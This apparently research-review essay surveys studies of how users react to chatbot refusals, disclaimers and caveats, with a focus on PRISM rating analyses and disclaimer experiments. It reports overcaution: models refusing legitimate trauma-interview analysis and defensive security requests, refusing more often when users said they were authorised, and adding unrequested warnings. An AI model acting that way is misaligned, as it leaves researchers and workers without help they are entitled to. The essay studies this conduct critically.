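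Refusals can distort researchers' results. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence. The models refused a large share of the requests, most often because they treated the survivors' experiences as too graphic. They also often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which were central to the original study. The researchers considered this a serious problem because an analysis of the remaining answers would leave out much of what the interviews were about.

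Security research suggests that stating a legitimate role doesn't always help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined requests from student teams defending computer systems against professional attackers in a competition. Models released in 2024 refused a minority of these legitimate requests, but refused more often when students said they were authorised or were on the defending team. Removing such statements from refused requests made refusals less common.

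Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat these statements as suspicious because attackers make them too. A security worker who gives an honest explanation and then gets a refusal might feel accused of lying. But the study analysed the models' replies, not the students' feelings. It also counted generic guidance as a refusal, though some students may have found that guidance useful.

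Mental health professionals in Tang and colleagues' survey rated refusals as roughly neutral, but they were judging replies to people seeking support, not refusals of their own requests.

Some of these complaints may be out of date. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) tested six leading models on books that people had tried to restrict in American libraries and schools. The models declined to discuss these books in fewer than one in a thousand tests, but they added cautionary language more often than for other books, by 8 to 15 percentage points. Librarians and teachers may therefore now deal with warnings more than refusals. Discussing *Lolita* is a milder request than writing an offensive joke, though, so the result doesn't show that comedians would get the help they wanted today.

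### Tests that would separate expertise from other differences

None of the studies described here compares how experts and novices in a subject react to the same refusal or disclaimer. Researchers could adapt Nahar and colleagues' experiment, which measured people's need for cognitive closure and then showed them answers and refusals, by replacing the personality measure with a test of subject knowledge. A test would be better than self-ratings, which partly reflect confidence.

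Experts also differ from novices in age, education and what they use chatbots for, and any of these could explain a difference in how they react. Researchers could reduce this problem by teaching a subject to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices before showing everyone the same replies. Any difference between the halves would then be due to the lesson. But a short lesson can't reproduce years of practice, so the researchers would still need to study working professionals.

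These studies also did not test whether stating one's profession changes how a refusal feels. Stating it can change the reply itself, since models in Flathers and colleagues' mental health cases added disclaimers less often when a clinician seemed to be asking. A fair test would therefore have to use the same replies whether or not users state their profession. Researchers could ask nurses to request information about a drug, randomly assign half of them to mention their job, and then randomly give each nurse either an answer or a refusal. This would show whether a refusal lowers satisfaction more among nurses who have mentioned their job. Researchers could then test whether adding "I can't confirm that you're a nurse" makes the refusal easier to accept, because it explains the limit, or more insulting, because it questions the nurse's word.

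## Do some users want caveats?

On average, people rate refusals far below answers, and general disclaimers barely change their trust. These averages don't show whether some people want a chatbot to admit its limits while others find this tiresome. Researchers can ask people what they want or observe what they choose, and the two methods sometimes give different results.

### Reactions to a spoken disclaimer

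Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) tested a disclaimer on voice assistants, before current chatbots existed, in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*. They had 32 adults read out four questions about medicines, each to a different simulated assistant with its own name and voice. All four assistants gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful in the circumstances. In one question, a person with asthma who took a blood thinner asked about a headache, and the assistant suggested aspirin and similar painkillers.

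Two of the four assistants ended by saying that their information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". The researchers also varied whether the assistant repeated the question accurately or garbled it, and each participant heard every combination once.

After reading the answers, participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 of the 128 cases, look for more information in 43, contact a health professional in 23 and do nothing in eight. Half of the answers had a disclaimer, which raised the share of cases where participants would contact a professional from 6% (four of 64) to 30% (19 of 64).

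That is a large effect compared with those in other disclaimer experiments. The published test statistic (43.5) is much higher than the roughly 12 that a standard test gives for these counts, but chance is an unlikely explanation with either figure. A better reason for caution is that participants only said what they would do, and the disclaimer had mentioned a doctor moments before the researchers asked. Bickmore and colleagues also don't report whether the disclaimer made people less likely to follow the harmful advice. Garbling the question did seem to reduce this, as people said they would follow the advice in 21 cases after a garbled version and 33 after an accurate one.

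At the end, 17 of the 32 participants chose an assistant with a disclaimer for future questions about medicines. In interviews, some thought the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional. One said that "real companies always have a disclaimer". Others found it reassuring or valued the reminder to check the advice before acting on it.

Other participants saw little point in the disclaimer. One said it was "stating the obvious", because nobody would expect an assistant to be a doctor. Another thought the company was just protecting itself legally. Some found that the extra sentence made a spoken answer harder to take in, and some expected to stop taking the warning seriously if they heard it every time.

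A participant could evidently approve of disclaimers for other people and still find them discouraging. One said disclaimers were important because people might otherwise believe misinformation, but also said that hearing a disclaimer made them wonder why they were wasting time with the assistant instead of going to a professional.

Seventeen out of 32 is weak evidence about users in general. Even if the participants were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 69%, so people who prefer a disclaimer could be a minority or a clear majority. The participants were also well educated, and all were native English speakers.

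The choice itself is also hard to interpret. Two of the four assistants had disclaimers, so about 16 of the 32 participants would probably have chosen one if nobody cared about disclaimers, or if half loved them and half hated them. Participants did care about the repeated question, as 25 chose an assistant that got it right. Some of those who chose an assistant with a disclaimer may have done so because it seemed to listen well.

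### Separating taste from noise

To measure how much people really differ, researchers need to separate several things that affect a rating. A simple model does this:

rating = *a* + *u* + (*b* + *v*) × *C* + *e*

Here *a* is the average rating of replies without a caveat, and *u* is how generously this person rates replies in general. *C* is 1 if the reply has a caveat and 0 if it doesn't. The average effect of a caveat is *b*, and *v* is how far this person's reaction differs from that average. Finally, *e* is noise, such as a passing mood or a misclick.

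Suppose replies without a caveat get an average rating of 5 out of 7, and caveats lower ratings by 1 point on average. A generous rater with *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 1.5 would, apart from noise, give a plain reply 5.5 and a reply with a caveat 6. This person likes caveats even though raters on average don't. Another person might give both replies a 6 because they rate everything highly, not because they like caveats.

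If each person rates one reply of each kind, subtracting one rating from the other removes the effect of how generous that person is, but not the noise in the ratings. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1, noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.4. People would therefore appear to have very different tastes even if they all reacted identically.

Repeated ratings reduce this noise. Let *t* be the standard deviation of people's true effects and *s* the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating. If each person rates *n* pairs of replies, the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences is

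*t*² / (*t*² + 2*s*²/*n*)

If *t* and *s* are both 1, real differences between people account for a third of the variation when each person rates one pair, and 83% when each rates ten. The pairs should cover different questions, or the researchers may mistake a dislike of one reply for a dislike of caveats. Spreading the ratings over several days would also help separate lasting tastes from moods.

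Researchers can estimate how many people like a caveat if they know its average effect and how much that effect varies from person to person. The two examples below use invented figures and assume that reactions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

In the first case, refusals lower satisfaction by 1.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 between people. Someone would have to be 1.9 standard deviations above the average to be indifferent, so only about 3% of people like refusals. In the second case, a disclaimer has an average effect of 0, so if reactions vary at all, half of people like it and half dislike it.

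In the second example, the spread determines whether the disagreement matters. If the standard deviation is 0.1 points, almost nobody's rating changes noticeably. If it is 1 point, about 16% of people rate replies with the disclaimer more than a point higher and about 16% more than a point lower. The German disclaimer experiment found a near-zero average effect on trust, which is compatible with either spread.

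The average of −1.9 in the first example is close to what Nahar and colleagues found for knowledge refusals, but the spread is invented because they didn't estimate it. Their statistical models allowed for how generously each participant rated and for differences between questions, but not for how each person reacted to refusals. They did test need for cognitive closure, which could explain part of *v*. Their data could provide a first estimate of the rest, since many participants rated several refusals. However, the many ratings at the bottom of the scale would hide some differences.

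### What people say they want

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains both stated preferences and ratings from the same people. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries answered a survey about how AI models should behave. Most of them then had about six conversations with AI models. Participants chose the opening prompt for each conversation, up to four models answered it, and participants rated each reply from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

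*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed data from the 1,396 participants who completed at least one conversation. These participants disagreed more about the importance of safety than about the importance of helpfulness. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average (standard deviation 25.1) and that of helpfulness at 89.6 (standard deviation 14.3). However, someone who wants safe replies doesn't necessarily want warnings in them.

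The survey also had a free-text box for anything else that mattered, and 332 people used it. Some wanted an AI to admit its limits. One wrote, "If it doesn't know an answer it says so." Some wanted it to be honest about being an AI, while others wanted it to seem human. Several resented what they saw as censorship, including one who didn't want to feel judged by the developers.

These comments show that some people want knowledge refusals and AI caveats, at least in principle. They don't show how many, because Kirk and colleagues summarised the themes without counting them and most participants left the comment box empty. A person could want an AI to admit ignorance and still resent a policy refusal.

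People's stated preferences seem fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original participants returned after two years and reread the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023. Although many now used chatbots far more often, 92% agreed that the instructions still reflected their preferences. Seeing their old words may have encouraged them to agree. When offered the chance, 47% changed their instructions, though most of the changes were small.

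In 2025, OpenAI gathered views from more than 1,000 people and concluded that no single set of behaviours was likely to suit everyone. It suggested personalisation as part of the answer. Its CoVal project uses criteria written by members of the public to measure how far models' behaviour differs from what different people want. OpenAI warns that these criteria can be incomplete or ambiguous. The criteria also reflect what people say they want, which may differ from what they would choose in a conversation.

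### What their ratings show

Kirk and colleagues ran a simple regression on the PRISM ratings and found that replies containing refusal phrases scored 9.0 points lower, while those containing phrases such as "As an AI language model" scored 2.3 points lower. This agrees with other evidence that people mind a caveat less than a refusal. But the regression compared replies to different prompts, and its phrase lists overlapped, so it can't cleanly separate the effect of caveats from that of refusals.

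Kirk and colleagues also report that when at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. If one of four replies is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time, so the figure isn't evidence that participants avoided refusals.

The ratings also show why it matters how generously people score. In 40 cases, different people sent the same prompt and received an identical reply, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. Eight people who said "hello" and got the same offer of help rated it anywhere from 21 to 100. Much of that gap probably reflects how they used the scale, since their tastes in greetings are unlikely to differ so widely.

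Individual participants scored identical replies much more consistently. In 44 cases, two or more models gave a participant the same reply, and the participant's scores differed by only 6 points on average. But participants could usually see these replies side by side and may have matched the scores deliberately. Their scores might have differed more if they had rated the same reply again a week later.

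Chen and colleagues compared replies that the same person had rated in the same conversation, so that differences in how generously people rate would not affect the results. They counted refusals and AI caveats together, using phrases such as "as an AI", "I cannot provide" and "I do not have personal opinions". They counted cautions separately, including "please be careful" and advice to seek professional help. They then estimated how much each feature changed a person's ratings and how much this effect varied between people.

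| Feature of the reply | Average effect | Spread between people | Implied share who reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 5.56 | 4.39 | 90% |
| More refusal or AI caveat phrases | −2.14 | 3.43 | 27% |
| More caution phrases | 0.05 | 0.99 | 52% |

Each effect is the change in rating points when the feature increases by one standard deviation, and the spread is the standard deviation of that effect across people. The last column can be calculated from the other two if people's effects are normally distributed. For refusal and AI caveat phrases, the average effect is 2.14 points below zero, or 2.14 / 3.43 ≈ 0.62 standard deviations, so about 27% of people would have a positive effect.

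This is the most direct evidence that a minority of users prefer replies with such language, but its size is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues also estimated the spread with a method that relies on fewer assumptions. It gave a variance of 4.5 (a standard deviation of about 2.1), which implies that 16% of people reward the language. The 95% confidence interval for the variance included zero and reached 15.4, so the share could be anywhere from zero to about 29%.

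The true spread probably isn't zero. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 datasets in which people had no lasting differences in their reactions to this language. The largest test statistic in any of them was 3.7, compared with 29.9 in the real data. The estimated spread also hardly changed when they allowed for the type of conversation and the length of the prompt, so it doesn't seem to come just from some people asking longer or more controversial questions.

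But people who reward this language may not like being refused. About 60% of the conversations were about participants' values or controversial subjects, where "I do not have personal opinions" could seem appropriately neutral. The average penalty was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial subjects than in unguided ones. Someone who appreciated neutrality about abortion might still be annoyed if a chatbot refused to help with a spreadsheet. Chen and colleagues counted refusals and AI caveats together, so their estimates can't show which of the two these people liked.

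The result for caution phrases is close to the second invented example. The average effect was almost exactly zero, and the estimated variation between participants was small and not statistically significant. About half of the participants may have liked these phrases and half disliked them, but if the estimate is correct, only about 4% would have changed their rating by more than 2 points out of 100 in either direction.

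The less restrictive method couldn't rule out a much larger spread for caution phrases. The count was also a crude measure of disclaimers because it included words such as "risk", "safety" and "ethical" wherever they appeared. A reply about the risks of mountaineering would have scored highly even if it had no disclaimer.

Both kinds of language may have seemed more intrusive in this study than they would today. Kirk and colleagues asked the models to answer in about 50 words, so a sentence beginning "As an AI" could take up much of the reply. The models also date from 2023, when such phrases were more common.

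### Which users like them?

Even if a minority of people like caveats, a chatbot may struggle to identify them. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated their reaction to refusal and AI caveat phrases in each half. The correlation between the two estimates was only 0.02. This is consistent with the evidence of lasting differences between people, because simulations with differences of the estimated size produced equally low correlations. Six conversations per person can be enough to show that people differ, but too few to show how a particular person reacts.

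Adding people's demographic details and experience with AI to a model that predicted which replies they would prefer made its predictions 0.55 percentage points worse. The test covered many features of the replies, so a particular trait could still be linked to a liking for caveats.

In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) looked for such links with personality. Participants adjusted the style of a model's replies until they liked them. More agreeable people tended to prefer more authoritative replies, while more neurotic people tended to prefer less authoritative ones. If this is true, the same hedge might please some users and disappoint others. But only ten people took part, so one or two unusual participants could have produced any of these patterns. The study also didn't test refusals or caveats.

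### Comparing wishes with choices

Chen and colleagues found only weak evidence that people who say they care about safety react better to refusals and AI caveats. The average ratings penalty for this language was 2.14 points. For people who ranked safety one standard deviation higher relative to other priorities, the estimated penalty was 0.40 points smaller, at 1.74. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially as it was one of several such comparisons. For caution phrases, the effect on ratings rose by 0.19 points per standard deviation, which was also not significant.

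However, people who ranked safety higher did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had judged safe. Replies with more caution phrases weren't seen as any safer once Chen and colleagues had controlled for other features. These people therefore seem to have valued something that readers recognise as safety but that a count of warnings doesn't capture. Adding disclaimers may do little for the users who care most about safety.

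Kirk and colleagues suggest other reasons why people's stated wishes might differ from their choices. People may say that safety matters because they think they should. They may also care about it but discuss topics where it hardly comes up, such as recipes. Some may want AI in general to be cautious but enjoy talking to a less restrained model during a study.

More specific requests may be a better guide to what users want. Chen and colleagues found that participants whose written comments on their conversations asked for shorter answers were less inclined to reward length. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. They couldn't run the same test for refusals, because their software detected complaints about refusals or evasive answers from only 3% of participants and had probably missed others. Still, by analogy, asking "Should I tell you when I'm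 unsure?" might reveal more about whether someone wants caveats than asking how much they value safety.

People can also misjudge how best to convey their preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately by making choices than by writing instructions. Many didn't recognise which method worked better for them, and delegated decisions to an AI that used the less accurate one. The experiment wasn't about caveats, but it is a reason for caution about settings that rely entirely on users' descriptions of what they want.

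Users' choices are also an imperfect guide to what they want. In Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM, participants talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. The ratings and rankings agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time, although people gave both in the same sitting. So when users' later choices don't match what they said they wanted in a survey, the mismatch may be partly noise.

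People's behaviour during these conversations matched their judgements even less. The model they wrote to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. People may write more to a model because they like it or because they are still trying to get a proper answer.

In the follow-up, an automated grader also scored replies from 1 to 10 on how far they committed to a clear position instead of hedging. On average, these scores had no detectable relationship with participants' ratings after accounting for length and other traits. Kirk and colleagues did not estimate how much this relationship varied between people.

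*RAW* (2026) uses logs of ordinary chats, which are less artificial than ratings, to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to continue a conversation. It adjusts for the tendency of users with risky prompts to stop sooner anyway. The estimated drop was 17.4 percentage points for the March 2023 release of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November 2023 release and 9.8 for the January 2024 release.

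These are average effects, but some users appear in the logs many times, so researchers could check whether the same people repeatedly leave after a refusal while others carry on. They would still need to ask some of the people who leave why they do, since a user may be annoyed or may accept the refusal and have nothing more to ask.

Users' stated preferences and choices don't show whether a caveat is good for them. In a study by Bickmore and colleagues, participants had no clear overall preference for assistants with disclaimers, but far more of them said they would contact a professional after hearing one. If users could switch disclaimers off, some who did might not call a doctor when they otherwise would have. A developer could test this by asking users for their preference, randomly following or overriding it on harmless practice questions, and recording how often each group double-checked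 answers that were wrong.
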